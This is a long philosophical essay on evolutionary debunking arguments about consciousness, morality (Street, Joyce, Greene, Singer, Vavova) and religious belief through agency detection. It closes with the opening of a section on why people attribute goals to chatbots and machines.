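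Philosophy Now's *The Illusion of Illusionism* takes the second position, arguing that someone with toothache can't distinguish how the pain seems from how it is. A mirage can look like a lake when there is no lake, but on this view nothing can seem to hurt without hurting. Strong illusionists answer that "seeming" here means only judging, and that people can judge falsely. Chalmers imagines a long dialogue in which neither side persuades the other. The illusionist says her theory predicts that people will find it obvious that they feel pain. The realist agrees, but says his evidence is that he is in pain, not that he finds it obvious. Kammerer (2022), in *How can you be so sure?*, argues that realists can't show that the premise "I am in pain" has the kind of support their argument needs.

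Chalmers ends on the realist side, but thinks neither side has a satisfactory answer yet. Illusionists would have to explain how having a mind without consciousness could be like this, and explaining people's judgements seems to him to miss the point. Realists would have to show that consciousness is closely tied to the processes that make people talk about it, so that people don't seem to be right about it only by luck.

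Part of the disagreement may be about what the word "consciousness" implies. In *Inflate and Explode*, Schwitzgebel (2020) accuses illusionists of building dubious claims into the concept, such as that people can't be wrong about their experiences or that experiences can't be reduced to anything physical. Illusionists then deny that anything fits the concept, he argues, as chemists did with phlogiston. A woman who says that her tooth hurts needn't believe either claim, so showing that both are false wouldn't show that she feels nothing. But according to Chalmers, the hard problem doesn't depend on those claims either. As long as her tooth hurts, she can ask why anything that happens in her brain should feel like that.

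## Evolutionary origins and moral questions

A person with a toothache usually believes that she is in pain and that the pain is bad. Natural selection can easily explain the second belief. An animal that enjoyed the feeling of its bones breaking would have left few descendants, so people today dislike such feelings and think them bad. This explanation works equally well whether or not pain really is bad.

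Philosophers who accept evolutionary explanations of moral intuitions disagree about what they mean for the question "What is right?" Sharon Street thinks the question has true answers that depend on what people value. Richard Joyce thinks people have no grounds for any answer. Joshua Greene and Peter Singer think evolution discredits only some moral intuitions, and that people can use the rest to answer the question.

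### Street's dilemma

Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, argues against realism about value, the view that some truths about what is good, right or worth doing don't depend on anybody's evaluative attitudes. A realist thinks that torture would be wrong even if everyone approved of it after long reflection. Street's argument runs as follows:

1. Natural selection has had an enormous influence on what people value.
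2. A realist must say either that this influence has no relation to the independent truths about value, or that it has one.
3. If it has none, most of our judgements about value are probably off track, unless we have been extraordinarily lucky.
4. If it has one, the relation must be that selection favoured ancestors who could recognise those truths, and this is a poor scientific explanation.
5. So realism can't give a satisfactory account of the relation.

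Street supports the first premise by pointing to judgements that are common across cultures. Most people think they have a greater duty to help their own children than to help strangers, and that they should repay kindness with kindness. Hardly anyone thinks that another person's kindness is a reason to harm them, although someone could think so. Chimpanzees also seem somewhat inclined to help other chimpanzees that have groomed them or shared food with them.

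Street proposes that natural selection gave people simple tendencies to feel that a situation calls for some response, rather than finished moral beliefs. On her account, these tendencies influenced what people judged to be right once they could reflect. If humans had evolved to be more like lions, men might often have felt that they should kill another man's children, and their considered morality would have been different too. She admits that the evolutionary details are speculative and asks what would follow if something like them were true.

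The Humanist's *Does Evolution Undercut Moral Knowledge?* questions whether evolution shapes the content of moral beliefs at all. Evolution may have given people only the ability to make moral judgements, while culture supplied the judgements. Street's first premise would then be false, but she says that other causes could replace evolution in her argument if their influence was extensive and they explained our values better than the truth of those values did. She would have to show this for culture, which may be harder, since the history of a moral belief often includes people arguing about it.

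The third premise is about realists who deny any relation. Street says that, on their view, forming our judgements is like setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat, which would get there only by luck. She concludes that our judgements are probably off track, which is stronger than the undercutting claim that they lack support. Her reason is that there are a huge number of possible systems of values, so a random draw would very rarely produce one that was mostly right, as with the numbers in Sober's urn.

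A realist may reply that people can correct distorted value judgements by thinking about them. Street answers that moral reflection consists of testing some value judgements against others. If evolution has distorted all of them, people can only test distorted judgements against other distorted judgements.

The fourth premise is about realists who say that selection favoured people who could recognise truths about value, much as it favoured fast cheetahs. Street calls this the tracking account and treats it as a scientific hypothesis. Her rival hypothesis, the adaptive link account, is that value judgements helped our ancestors because of the behaviour they caused. Just as a reflex makes people pull their hands away from a hot surface, the judgement that one should repay favours makes people help those who have helped them. Such a judgement can be useful whether or not it is true. Street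 argues that her hypothesis is simpler, because it needs no independent truths about value, and that it is clearer and explains more about why people value some things and not others.

People who misjudged the edge of a cliff fell off, so we can't explain why human eyesight is reliable without mentioning cliffs. To explain why people value their children, we have to mention that children die if nobody feeds them, but we don't seem to need the further fact that children are valuable.

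Street thinks it far-fetched that people are hopelessly wrong about value, and she blames realism for that conclusion. Her alternative is antirealism, on which truths about value depend on people's evaluative attitudes. On one version, a woman has a reason to do something if she would still think so in reflective equilibrium, the state she would reach by adjusting her value judgements until they fitted together. People can still make mistakes on this view. A man who thinks he should treat outsiders worse is wrong if he would give up that judgement after comparing it with everything else he values.

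On Street's view, people can still ask what is right, but they are asking what they would conclude after this kind of reflection. Evolution explains the values they start from, which is why what they are right to value so often helped their ancestors reproduce. People who started from very different values might correctly reach different answers. By this standard, men who had evolved like lions might be right to kill another man's children. A realist could object that Street has answered a different question and left the original one open. Street would reply that there is no other kind of value to ask about, because in her view nothing was valuable until there were creatures to value it.

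### Joyce's pill

Joyce imagines a pill that makes people believe Napoleon lost the Battle of Waterloo, and another that makes them believe he won. Suppose a woman has always believed that he lost, then discovers that someone once slipped her the first pill. Her belief happens to be true, but she should stop relying on it until she has checked a history book.

Biologists explain the evolution of moral beliefs by their practical benefits, and the explanation doesn't assume that any act was ever really right or wrong. Joyce, quoted in Kahane's *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments* (2011), concludes that people have "no grounds one way or the other" for keeping these beliefs and should suspend judgement until they find independent evidence. This leaves open the question of what is right.

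The woman knows where to look for evidence about Waterloo, but it is much less clear what would count as independent evidence that lying is wrong, because people normally test moral claims against their intuitions about other moral claims. If there is no such evidence, the question of what is right may have an answer that nobody can find, like the question about Henry VIII and the custard.

Joyce has also argued that moral beliefs are probably false. The evolution of moral beliefs doesn't give him grounds for thinking that moral facts are unlikely to exist, so he needs independent grounds, like those people have for doubting that the CIA is tapping a friend's phone.

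In a later book, *Morality: From Error to Fiction*, Joyce gives three independent arguments against the existence of moral facts. Jaquet (2025), in *Some Concerns about Richard Joyce’s Morality*, finds all of them unpersuasive. He objects that the first presupposes that the world contains only physical facts. The second is that moral facts would require moral responsibility. Only the third is about whether moral intuitions are trustworthy, and Jaquet thinks Joyce's reasons for distrusting them are unconvincing. Even if the intuitions were untrustworthy, people would only lose a reason to believe in moral facts, whereas the first two arguments are meant to show that there are none.

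If there are no moral facts, people should reject the question of which act is morally right, because every direct answer assumes that some act is. Joyce suggests that talk of right and wrong may still be useful enough to keep as a fiction, which people accept in practice without believing it.

Joyce and Street start from nearly the same evolutionary story, and Kahane traces their disagreement to other commitments. Joyce thinks realism is correct about what moral words mean, so he has to accept the sceptical result. Street treats realism as a claim about value that has to fit with our other value judgements, so she can reject it because it implies that most of them are wrong. Evidence about evolution can't settle which view of realism is right.

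### Discounting some intuitions

Greene and Singer use evolutionary explanations to challenge particular moral intuitions. Suppose a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. Many people think it is acceptable to divert it onto a side track where it will kill one person, but wrong to push one person in front of it to save the five. Greene suggests that our ancestors evolved a strong negative reaction to violence at close quarters because it had always been a danger, and that killing at a distance by pulling a lever is too recent to produce the same reaction. Singer thinks it shouldn't matter morally whether someone kills in a way that was possible a million years ago or in a way that became possible only two hundred years ago.

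Greene and Singer both use this explanation against deontology, the view that some acts are wrong even when they would have the best results. They favour utilitarianism, the view that people should do whatever produces the most well-being overall, counting everyone equally. But if the difference between pushing and diverting doesn't matter, both might be acceptable or both might be wrong. To conclude that people should push, Greene and Singer also need the judgement that saving five lives justifies causing one death. So their answer comes from the intuitions they keep, and they have to show that those are more reliable than the one they discard.

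In 2001 Greene and four colleagues published a brain-scanning study that became the best-known evidence for this approach. They ran two experiments with nine volunteers each and used 60 dilemmas. Some were not moral, such as whether to travel by bus or train. They sorted the moral ones into "personal" dilemmas, such as pushing someone in front of the trolley, and "impersonal" ones, such as diverting it. The volunteers read each dilemma and judged whether the proposed action was appropriate. Brain areas associated with emotion were more active during the personal dilemmas. Volunteers who called a personal harm appropriate also took longer to answer than those who called it inappropriate, which suggested that they had to overcome an emotional reaction.

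In 2009 Jonathan McGuire and colleagues reanalysed the response times and found that the difference came from a few dilemmas in which almost everyone quickly condemned the proposed action. When they removed these dilemmas, the difference disappeared. Greene accepted that they had overturned his interpretation of the response times, but maintained that other evidence still supported his theory.

Even if the original result had held up, it wouldn't have shown that the intuition against pushing is mistaken. A brain scan can suggest that someone reacted emotionally, but not that natural selection produced the reaction or that acceptable acts provoke it as often as wrong ones. Someone horrified by the idea of pushing may be responding to something that matters, such as the use of a person as a tool. Researchers also can't measure how often the intuition is correct without first deciding which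 acts are wrong.

Derek Parfit drew a weaker conclusion about a different intuition. People would rather have had a great pain yesterday than have a smaller one tomorrow, a preference Parfit thought irrational. He said that an evolutionary explanation of this preference leaves open whether it is justified. The explanation only rules out the argument that the preference must be justified because everyone has it.

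Kahane thinks this is sometimes too weak. If only an intuition could have supported a belief, discrediting the intuition leaves no other justification to look for. Even if another justification is possible, people normally look for one because they already have a reason to think the belief is true. Without the intuition, they may have no more reason to look than the walker had to look for a leopard.

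### How far the argument spreads

Selective debunking requires discrediting some intuitions while keeping others, and Kahane doubts that this can be done. Greene argues that people neglect distant children in need because humans evolved among neighbours and had no contact with anyone far away. He infers that we should help distant children too. But evolution also explains why people think they should help children nearby, so someone could use Greene's argument to conclude that they needn't help anybody.

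Singer replies that evolution favours helping relatives and people who reciprocate, so it can't explain the belief that everyone's interests count equally. He thinks this belief comes from reason. Kahane answers with the example of a man who spends his life counting the blades of grass in his garden. A neighbour tells him that his garden isn't special, and that if he should count any grass, he should count all the grass in the world. The neighbour's reasoning is consistent, but if counting the grass in one garden is pointless, so is counting the rest. Similarly, if the evolutionary origin of our concern for the people close to us discredits it, extending that concern to everyone doesn't make it better supported.

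Utilitarians also have to say what makes a life go well, and most of them mention pleasure and pain. The belief that pain is bad is one of the easiest moral beliefs to explain by natural selection. Kahane (2014) argues in *Evolution and impartiality* that this creates a dilemma for Singer and Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek, who had used evolution to argue against the view that people may favour themselves or their families. Either their argument also discredits the belief that pain is bad, or that belief can be defended somehow, and then people can defend favouring their families too.

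Kahane allows that a debunker could try to discount each belief according to how much evolution influenced it. He points out that values vary so much between cultures that natural selection is very unlikely to explain all of them directly, and that a partial influence would justify only a partial loss of confidence. But he thinks the influence is much wider than Greene and Singer suppose, and that any moral view that survived the discounting would look unfamiliar. It might even be that well-being is unimportant, an outcome he calls "more Nietzsche than Singer".

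His objection therefore shows that a debunker can't choose between answers to the trolley problem by testing only one side's intuitions. She would also have to investigate the origins of the judgement that five deaths are worse than one. The objection doesn't restore the discredited intuition against pushing or show which answer is correct.

### Third-factor replies

Some realists respond to Street by explaining why evolved beliefs would match moral truths even though neither causes the other. In *The epistemological challenge to metanormative realism*, Enoch (2010) thinks this correlation is what realists most need to explain. As Philosophical Disquisitions (2010) explains his argument, two sets of facts can be correlated because one is made up of the other, because one causes the other, or because a third factor is responsible for both. Realists like Enoch can use only the third explanation.

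Enoch's third factor is survival, or whatever else evolution promotes, which he assumes is at least somewhat good. Natural selection gave people beliefs that helped them survive, including the belief that they should protect their children. If survival is good, protecting children is good too, so the belief is true even if selection favoured it only because it helped people survive.

Erik Wielenberg bases his argument on rights rather than survival. According to Moral Apologetics' *Wielenberg on Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, he argues that if rights exist, creatures with certain cognitive faculties have them, and that those faculties evolved because they were useful. If people also need such faculties to think about rights, then anyone who believes she has rights has those faculties. So if rights exist, she does have rights, and her belief isn't correct by luck.

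Enoch's and Wielenberg's arguments both start from a moral claim. Street calls this kind of reply "trivially question-begging", because evolution would have led us to think survival good whether it was or not. Parfit defended it by arguing that nobody can show that evolution gave us true moral beliefs without assuming that some moral claims are true, just as nobody can show that a clock is right without assuming something about what time it is. He is right about what anyone can prove, but people can check a clock against other clocks that don't share its faults, whereas the moral claims that Enoch and Wielenberg start from are among those in doubt.

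A philosopher among the men who had evolved like lions could also use a third-factor argument. He might assume that spreading one's own family line is good, point out that killing another man's children helps to do this, and conclude that evolution had given the men reliable moral beliefs. His argument would have the same form as Enoch's, so we need some other reason to prefer Enoch's assumption.

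In *Darwin and moral realism*, Skarsaune (2011) tries to avoid this problem by arguing that, whether a certain moral claim is true or false, a realist can accept one side of Street's dilemma. If he is right, the dilemma gives realists nothing new to worry about. But he hasn't shown that the claim is true, so his reply doesn't help anyone who was already unsure.

Realists often start from the claim that pain is bad, because it seems hard to doubt. Street asks them what they mean by pain. If they mean a sensation that a creature dislikes and wants to stop, its badness depends partly on the creature's attitude, as she claims. If they mean a sensation that people could have enjoyed, it is no longer obviously bad. A patient with a broken leg might take a drug that made him enjoy the sensation. He would still have good reasons to let the leg heal, such as wanting to walk, but getting rid of the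 sensation wouldn't be one of them.

### What a debunker may assume

The dispute over third factors depends on whether people may rely on any moral beliefs while defending the others. Vavova argues in *Debunking Evolutionary Debunking* that debunkers confuse the complaint that people have no good reason to think their moral beliefs are right with the complaint that they have good reason to think those beliefs are wrong.

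The first complaint proves too much if a good reason must be independent of everything in doubt. Nobody could give such a reason for trusting their senses, because they would have to set aside everything they had learned by seeing, hearing or touching, including the theory of evolution. People would then have to give up all their beliefs, and the debunker wouldn't need to mention evolution.

Vavova thinks a debunker should offer evidence of error in our moral beliefs. In *The Limits of Rational Belief Revision*, Vavova points out that evolution's indifference to truth is not enough. Selection favoured useful beliefs about cliffs and tigers, and these are mostly true, because false ones got people killed. The debunker also has to claim that useful moral beliefs are often false. This is plausible, since it may once have been useful to distrust people who looked different, but it is wrong to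 discriminate against them. But anyone who uses this example is relying on a moral belief, that discrimination is wrong.

Vavova argues that the evolutionary story doesn't lead to moral scepticism, whether or not people may make moral assumptions. If they may, they can start from claims such as "pain is bad" and use them to correct other beliefs. If they may not, morality could be about anything, including throwing oneself off cliffs, so nobody can tell whether useful moral beliefs tend to be false.

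One objection is that people can recognise a bad method without knowing the answer, as with Sober's slip from the urn. Vavova discusses a similar case, in which someone who knows nothing about American history draws the name of the 19th president from a hat. She replies that this person already knows an important fact, that the slip has no connection with who was president. A debunker who says that evolution has no connection with moral truth is making a similar claim and needs a reason for it.

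A more cautious debunker could suspend judgement about whether useful and true moral beliefs differ. She would then have no evidence that her moral beliefs are mistaken, but she wouldn't know how reliable they are either. In terms of Bayes' rule, she wouldn't know the likelihood ratio, whereas someone who knew that evolution was unrelated to moral truth could set it at 1. Vavova replies that this returns to the first complaint, which treats beliefs as guilty until proven innocent. But a person can reasonably lose some confidence in an instrument when she learns that its maker never tested it for accuracy, even without evidence that it is wrong. The two sides disagree about whether moral intuition is like this instrument or is so basic that people have to trust it as they trust their senses.

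On Vavova's version, evolutionary debunking arguments also threaten anyone who thinks morality is about more than spreading one's genes, not only realists, who believe in moral truths independent of our attitudes. Kahane thinks the arguments make sense only if there are such truths for evolution to miss. Street still seems to have an advantage, since she thinks people find out what is right by reflecting on the values they already have, wherever those came from.

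If Vavova's argument works, people who think that pain is bad can reasonably go on thinking so after they learn how the belief evolved, though she doesn't claim to have shown that anyone's moral beliefs are true. People who were unsure whether it is wrong to push someone in front of a trolley will be as unsure as before and have to look for moral arguments on either side.

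## Agency detection and the question of God

In *The Natural History of Religion* (1757), Hume separated the question of what foundation religion has in reason from the question of how it originates in human nature. He answers the first in a few lines, saying that the order we see in nature shows that nature has an intelligent author. The rest of the book is about the origin of religion, which he thought had almost nothing to do with that argument.

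Hume thinks the order of nature was too familiar to make early people curious. They worried about storms, illness, war and harvests, whose causes they couldn't see. People tend to imagine that everything is like themselves, and see faces in the moon and armies in the clouds. So early people took the unknown causes of their troubles to be beings with thoughts and passions, whom they could please or offend. Hume adds that gamblers and sailors, whose lives depend heavily on chance, are especially superstitious.

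This account would explain belief in many gods equally well whether or not nature had an author, and Hume doesn't use it to argue for or against one. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *David Hume*, he investigated religion's foundation in reason in a separate book, the *Dialogues concerning Natural Religion*. One of the book's characters attacks the argument from the order of nature at length.

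Sigmund Freud made a similar separation in *The Future of an Illusion* (1927). He thought people believe in a protective God because they still want the protection their fathers gave them as children. He called this belief an illusion, meaning that a wish plays a prominent part in producing it, whether or not it is true. A poor girl who believes that a prince will marry her has an illusion, even though such marriages occasionally happen. Freud said that he wasn't judging whether religious doctrines are true.

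He then comes close to judging them anyway. He remarks that it would be very odd if the universe were arranged just as we would wish, and odder still if our ignorant ancestors had discovered this. But if wishes produce the doctrines, the doctrines will match the wishes whether or not God exists. The match therefore makes the belief poor evidence for God, but it is not evidence against him. Freud could add that the world seldom gives people what they want, but that would be a separate argument about the world.

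### From a noise to a god

In *Faces in the Clouds*, the anthropologist Guthrie (1993) argues that wishful thinking can't explain all religious belief, because many people believe in gods and demons that terrify them. He returns to Hume's idea that people see the world as humanlike. What people see and hear is often ambiguous, so they have to guess, and he thinks they guess first at whatever would matter most if it were there. For example, it is safer for a hiker to mistake a boulder for a bear than the reverse. Other humans usually matter most to people, so people see persons and purposes everywhere.

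Guthrie noticed the habit in himself on the evening his publisher accepted the book. He was walking in heavy rain when a horizontal shower hit his legs, and he was indignant at the unfairness. Then he saw that the water came from a lawn sprinkler. Guthrie thinks that people produce gods by attributing human qualities to the world, whereas most people think that gods exist independently of this habit and that religion attributes human qualities to them.

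He compares the strategy to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should try to believe in God because they could gain an eternal reward and would lose little if they were wrong. Pascal's advice applies even if God probably doesn't exist.

Guthrie's hiker, who mistakes a boulder for a bear, will soon see the mistake and stop believing there is a bear. Van Leeuwen and van Elk complain in *Seeking the Supernatural* that Guthrie never explains why people don't discard their impressions of invisible beings in the same way.

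The psychologist Justin Barrett tried to fill this gap. He proposed that people have a "hyperactive agency detection device", a mental system that readily infers the presence of an agent, meaning anything that moves by itself and pursues goals. The blog Vridar (2020) gives the example of a visitor to a castle who sees a sword fall. Swords don't move by themselves, so if this one seems to move towards a goal, the device triggers a search for an agent. Finding nobody, she immediately believes, without reasoning, that someone unseen moved the sword. If she has heard that ghosts inhabit the castle, she may conclude, on reflection, that a ghost did it.

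Barrett and Jonathan Lanman later added an account of how people attribute thoughts to the agent they seem to detect. When a curtain moves and someone seems to be there, a man may use his ordinary ability to understand other people and conclude that his dead grandfather wants to visit on the anniversary of his death. Barrett and Lanman say that such experiences, belief in supernatural beings and people's talk about both reinforce one another. They don't claim that the experiences directly produce the belief. In both examples, someone already has the idea of a ghost or of a grandfather who survives death, so the detector may explain why belief persists without explaining how it began.

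### How good is the evidence?

The detector can explain belief in gods only if people detect agents too readily and their mistakes lead them to believe in supernatural beings. In *Belief as explanation*, Willard and Russell-Wilks (2025) find no evidence for an over-sensitive detector in almost 30 years of research. They don't dispute that people detect agents quickly, which even infants can do.

Supporters often cite a 1944 experiment by Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel, who showed people a short animation of geometric shapes moving around a box. Almost everyone described it as a human drama, with anger or jealousy. But Heider and Simmel had designed the shapes to move like agents, and the viewers didn't believe the shapes were alive. Later studies found that viewers stopped seeing the shapes as agents when researchers changed or removed one of the cues, which suggests that the detector is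 quite selective.

Willard and Russell-Wilks also cite work by Maij and colleagues, who found that people are more inclined to assume no agent is present when the cues are ambiguous, the opposite of what Barrett's theory predicts. People do often see faces in clouds and other objects, but their brains correct the mistake within about a quarter of a second, and seeing a face doesn't make them think the object is alive.

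False alarms depend heavily on what people expect. Szymanek and colleagues asked people to listen for voices in noisy recordings and found no general tendency to hear voices that weren't there. Listeners who expected many voices reported too many, and those who expected few missed some that were there. Marc Andersen and colleagues found a similar effect when people looked for beings in a virtual forest. Andersen explains this with the theory that the brain constantly predicts what it will perceive and relies more on its predictions when sensory information is unclear.

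Expectations would also affect a perfectly rational listener. Suppose a sound is twice as likely when a voice is present as when there is only noise. By Bayes' rule, someone who expects a voice 80% of the time should be 89% confident that she has heard one. Someone who expects a voice 10% of the time should be only 18% confident after hearing the same sound. So the fact that people with different expectations hear different things doesn't show that evolution biased them towards detecting agents.

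Willard and Russell-Wilks cite later work suggesting that people detect agents because they already believe in them. Some earlier studies had linked religious or paranormal belief with a readiness to detect agents, and supporters of Barrett's theory could take this link as evidence that detecting agents leads to belief.

Van Leeuwen and van Elk build their theory on this reversal. They distinguish general religious beliefs, such as that God exists, from personal ones, such as that God visited me in the hospital. On their theory, people learn most of their general beliefs from their culture. They then seek out places and activities that give them a sense of a presence, such as kneeling before a statue of Mary in a dimly lit cathedral, and use these experiences to form personal beliefs. Van Leeuwen and van Elk say that studies testing whether agency detection influences general beliefs have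 had unimpressive results.

Their theory doesn't explain where the culture got its gods. Willard and Russell-Wilks suggest that people invent supernatural minds to explain important events they can't otherwise explain. They point out that no one could mistake a movement in the bushes for most gods. Thinking about what a god wants also takes effort, whereas someone who thinks he has detected a predator should simply run.

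In one of Willard and Russell-Wilks's examples, a granary collapses on some people among the Azande of central Africa. The anthropologist E. E. Evans-Pritchard told the Azande that termites had caused it. They already knew this but wanted to know why the granary fell at that moment on those people, and their answer was witchcraft. Similarly, someone who thinks an angry god causes storms has an explanation for them and can try to keep the god happy. Willard and Russell-Wilks's theory fits many of the anthropological examples, but they haven't yet tested it directly.

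### From origin to unjustified belief

A debunking argument works only if its causal premise is true, so anyone who dismisses religion as the product of an over-sensitive agency detector is relying on a weak theory. The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued more broadly that religion is a natural phenomenon, not a supernatural one. In *In What Senses Might Religion be Natural?*, Visala and Barrett ask whether he means the same thing by "natural" as psychologists do. Psychologists mean that ordinary mental processes make religious ideas easy to form and spread. This could be true even if some of those ideas are correct, just as ordinary mental processes help people learn to count.

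Wilkins and Griffiths, in *Evolutionary debunking arguments in three domains*, give a more careful argument that doesn't depend on a single theory of religion. They use Kahane's two premises and test whether evolution is off-track on a subject by asking whether true beliefs about it helped our ancestors survive and reproduce because those beliefs were true. They call this kind of link between truth and evolutionary success a Milvian bridge, after the battle in 312 that the Roman emperor Constantine supposedly won because his Christian beliefs were true.

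Everyday beliefs about things like cliffs and tigers pass the test. Wilkins and Griffiths argue that religious beliefs fail it on all the leading theories. On one theory, an over-sensitive agency detector produces belief in gods, so the belief is a false alarm. Another theory is that costly religious commitments show others that a person belongs to the group and deserves its help. A third is that religion makes groups more cohesive. On the last two theories, Constantine could have won because his mainly Christian troops felt loyal to him or to one another, whether or not Christianity was true.

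Debunkers conclude that people would have religious beliefs even if all of those beliefs were false. This conclusion could still hold if Barrett's theory failed, since the other theories also explain religious belief without reference to whether it is true. But the conclusion is harder to draw from Willard and Russell-Wilks's theory. If people came to believe in gods by looking for explanations, they used an ability that often leads to the truth. A debunker would then have to show that gods are a bad explanation of storms or illness. Meteorologists and doctors have done much to show this by finding better explanations.

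### Does the argument threaten science too?

Cognition and Culture's *Is the spell broken?* objects that if evolutionary debunking works against religion, it works against every kind of belief. Scientists and theologians have both refined their ideas over many generations, so this refinement can't protect science from debunking without also protecting theology.

The philosopher Alvin Plantinga uses a related argument against people who believe in evolution but not in God. If unguided natural selection produced our minds, he argues, it selected them for survival and reproduction, so we have no reason to expect our beliefs to be true. But belief in unguided evolution is one of those beliefs, so anyone who holds it has a reason to doubt it.

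Wilkins and Griffiths answer that tracking the truth is one way an animal can survive, just as finding food efficiently is. The human brain makes up about 2% of the body's mass but uses about 20% of its oxygen, so it must do something useful, and they can't see what its basic function could be other than forming true beliefs. People make systematic mistakes because accuracy takes time and energy that they also need for other things.

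True beliefs about quantum physics did not help our ancestors survive, so Wilkins and Griffiths defend science indirectly. People can use their ordinary abilities to test scientific methods and correct their own errors, as they do when they measure the lines in the Müller-Lyer illusion. A theist can reply that people can use the same abilities to assess arguments for God, and that if those arguments are good, belief in God has an indirect defence too. This reply is correct, but the theist still has to produce good arguments.

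### Could God work through the detector?

Scholars disagree about whether psychological explanations of religion debunk it. *Debunking and fully apt belief* (2018) lists Michael Murray among those who say such explanations don't. Murray argues that God could have set up the world so that evolution would give people a tendency to believe in him. In that case, a biologist could explain the tendency without mentioning God, even though God was ultimately responsible for it.

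Plantinga makes a similar reply to Freud. Even if people believe in God because they wish for a father, God may have given them the wish so that they would come to know him. More generally, Plantinga argues that if God exists, he probably designed people to form true beliefs about him. A critic therefore can't show that the process behind belief in God is off-track without first arguing that God doesn't exist.

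This is a good reply to anyone who thinks a natural explanation automatically explains God away. But it gives someone who is undecided no reason to believe in God, just as the possibility that a ghost disturbs the magnetic field at Hampton Court is no reason to believe in ghosts.

The variety of gods also makes the reply less convincing. Hume notes that there were 30,000 gods in the time of the Greek poet Hesiod, and later a god of sneezing. If God gave people this tendency so that they would know him, it has led a great many of them to believe in other gods instead. Murray and Plantinga could answer that God had other purposes, or that people have corrupted an originally sound ability, but those theological claims would need their own support.

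McBrayer (2018), in *The Epistemology of Genealogies*, raises another difficulty for debunkers, who have to decide which of the detector's results to count before they can call it unreliable. If they count beliefs that another human is nearby, which are usually right, the detector is reliable, and belief in God would gain support from coming from it. If they count only beliefs about fairies, goblins, demons and gods, it looks very unreliable.

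A high success rate for agency detection isn't much help to a believer. Suppose a woman's agency detector goes off 1,000 times, and 980 times she finds a person or an animal. It is right at least 98% of the time, but that doesn't show whether an agent was there the other 20 times, when she found nothing. The debunker can't simply count those 20 as mistakes, because the debunker and the believer disagree about whether an unseen being was there.

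### A feeling of presence, an argument and the question itself

Suppose a woman believes in God only because she once felt a loving presence beside her hospital bed. If she learned that she would have had the feeling whether or not God was there, she should suspend judgement, like the man whose clock had stopped.

If people rarely detect agents who aren't there, a woman's feeling that God is present is harder to dismiss than Barrett's theory implied. But if she was already praying for God to visit her, her expectation may have produced the feeling, in which case it gives her little new reason to believe. Neither she nor a debunker can check how often people have such feelings when God is absent, so they may reasonably disagree about how much the feeling supports her belief.

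On van Leeuwen and van Elk's theory, few believers are in her position. Most learned from parents or teachers that God exists, and an experience like hers mainly supports the personal belief that God was with them. If a debunker discredits the experience, the general belief still rests on testimony. He would then have to ask how the parents and teachers knew, which is a question about history and religious authority as much as psychology. McBrayer notes that belief in God's love could also come from reflection or mystical experience, and that a debunker has to show which cause was at work.

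The origin of a belief matters much less when the believer relies on arguments. A man may have learned about God from his mother and later become convinced that the universe must have had a first cause. Whether he is right depends on whether the universe needs a cause and whether that cause would have to be God. The human tendency to suspect an agent when grass rustles doesn't bear on either question. He might have accepted a poor argument because he already believed its conclusion, but a critic would still have to find the fault in it.

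Explaining where an intuition comes from weakens some arguments for God more than this one. Willard and Russell-Wilks cite studies by Deborah Kelemen and others in which children and distracted adults tend to see things as having a purpose. If someone thinks God designed nature only because it looks designed, these studies weaken her reason. They have less effect on a detailed argument that physical laws would be very unlikely to permit life unless someone had chosen them, because its premises concern physics and probability.

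The main arguments against God don't depend on the detector either. Many atheists argue that a good and all-powerful God would not allow so much suffering. Explaining how people came to believe in God neither strengthens nor weakens that argument. Wilkins and Griffiths accept that their own argument has this limit, writing that "debunking is not disproving" and that independent reasons for religious belief are as good as they were before anyone explained its evolution.

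The question "Does God exist?" therefore still has an answer, if it is about a being who either exists or doesn't. Some theologians, such as Don Cupitt, have tried to remove supernatural claims from religion, and for them the question may need a different meaning. Wilkins and Griffiths observe that few ordinary believers accept this.

A castle visitor who learns that a sword fell because its hook was rusty may have no further reason to wonder about a ghost. But people also ask about God because they want to know why anything exists, or whether anyone will put right the suffering they see. Explaining why they felt a presence does not remove those reasons for asking, nor does it address the arguments Hume examined in the *Dialogues*.

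## Why people see goals in machines, and what follows

The woman who felt a loving presence beside her hospital bed has no way to check whether God was there. A man who feels that a chatbot is trying to keep him talking has a better chance of finding out whether he is right, because researchers can examine the chatbot and run it repeatedly. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude use large language models, programs that learn from enormous amounts of text to predict how a passage will continue. People often say that these models want things, make plans or deceive.

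A goal attribution is an observer's judgement that a system is pursuing a goal. Goal-directedness is a property of the system itself. A system has it if its behaviour is organised around reaching some outcome. Psychologists have studied goal attribution since the 1940s, and their findings are mostly about the observer.

### Triangles, infants and the sun

Supporters of Barrett's theory of religion often cite the best-known experiment, Heider and Simmel's *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior* (1944). Heider and Simmel showed three groups of undergraduate women a film of about two and a half minutes. In it, a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc move around a rectangle, part of which opens like a door. The 34 women in the first group only had to write down what happened. One described the film almost entirely in geometrical terms, though she once called the large triangle "he".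 The other 33 described living beings, usually people, and 19 of the women told a connected story.

The second group of 36 was told to treat the shapes as people, and 35 of them described the large triangle as aggressive, bad-tempered or something similar. Another 44 women watched the film in reverse. All but two still described human actions, but their stories varied much more.

Heider and Simmel wanted to know which features of the film produced these descriptions, not whether the descriptions were correct. For example, the small triangle and the disc probably seemed to be allies because they kept moving together. Heider and Simmel used words like "fight" and "chase" in their own summary because a purely geometrical one would have been too complicated. So a viewer who says the triangle is chasing the disc may only be choosing the shortest way to describe its path. There was a real purpose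 behind the chase, but it belonged to the people who moved the cardboard shapes between exposures.

Infants seem to attribute goals too. In 1995 György Gergely, Gergely Csibra and two colleagues repeatedly showed one-year-olds a small circle that jumped over a barrier to reach a larger circle. Then they removed the barrier. The infants looked longer when the small circle still jumped than when it went straight across, even though they had seen the jump before. Infants tend to look longer at things they don't expect, so they had probably expected the circle to take the shortest route. Other infants, who had seen the circle jump when nothing was in its way, showed no difference. The infants were responding to whether the movement suited the circle's surroundings, which is a more sensible cue to a goal than movement alone.

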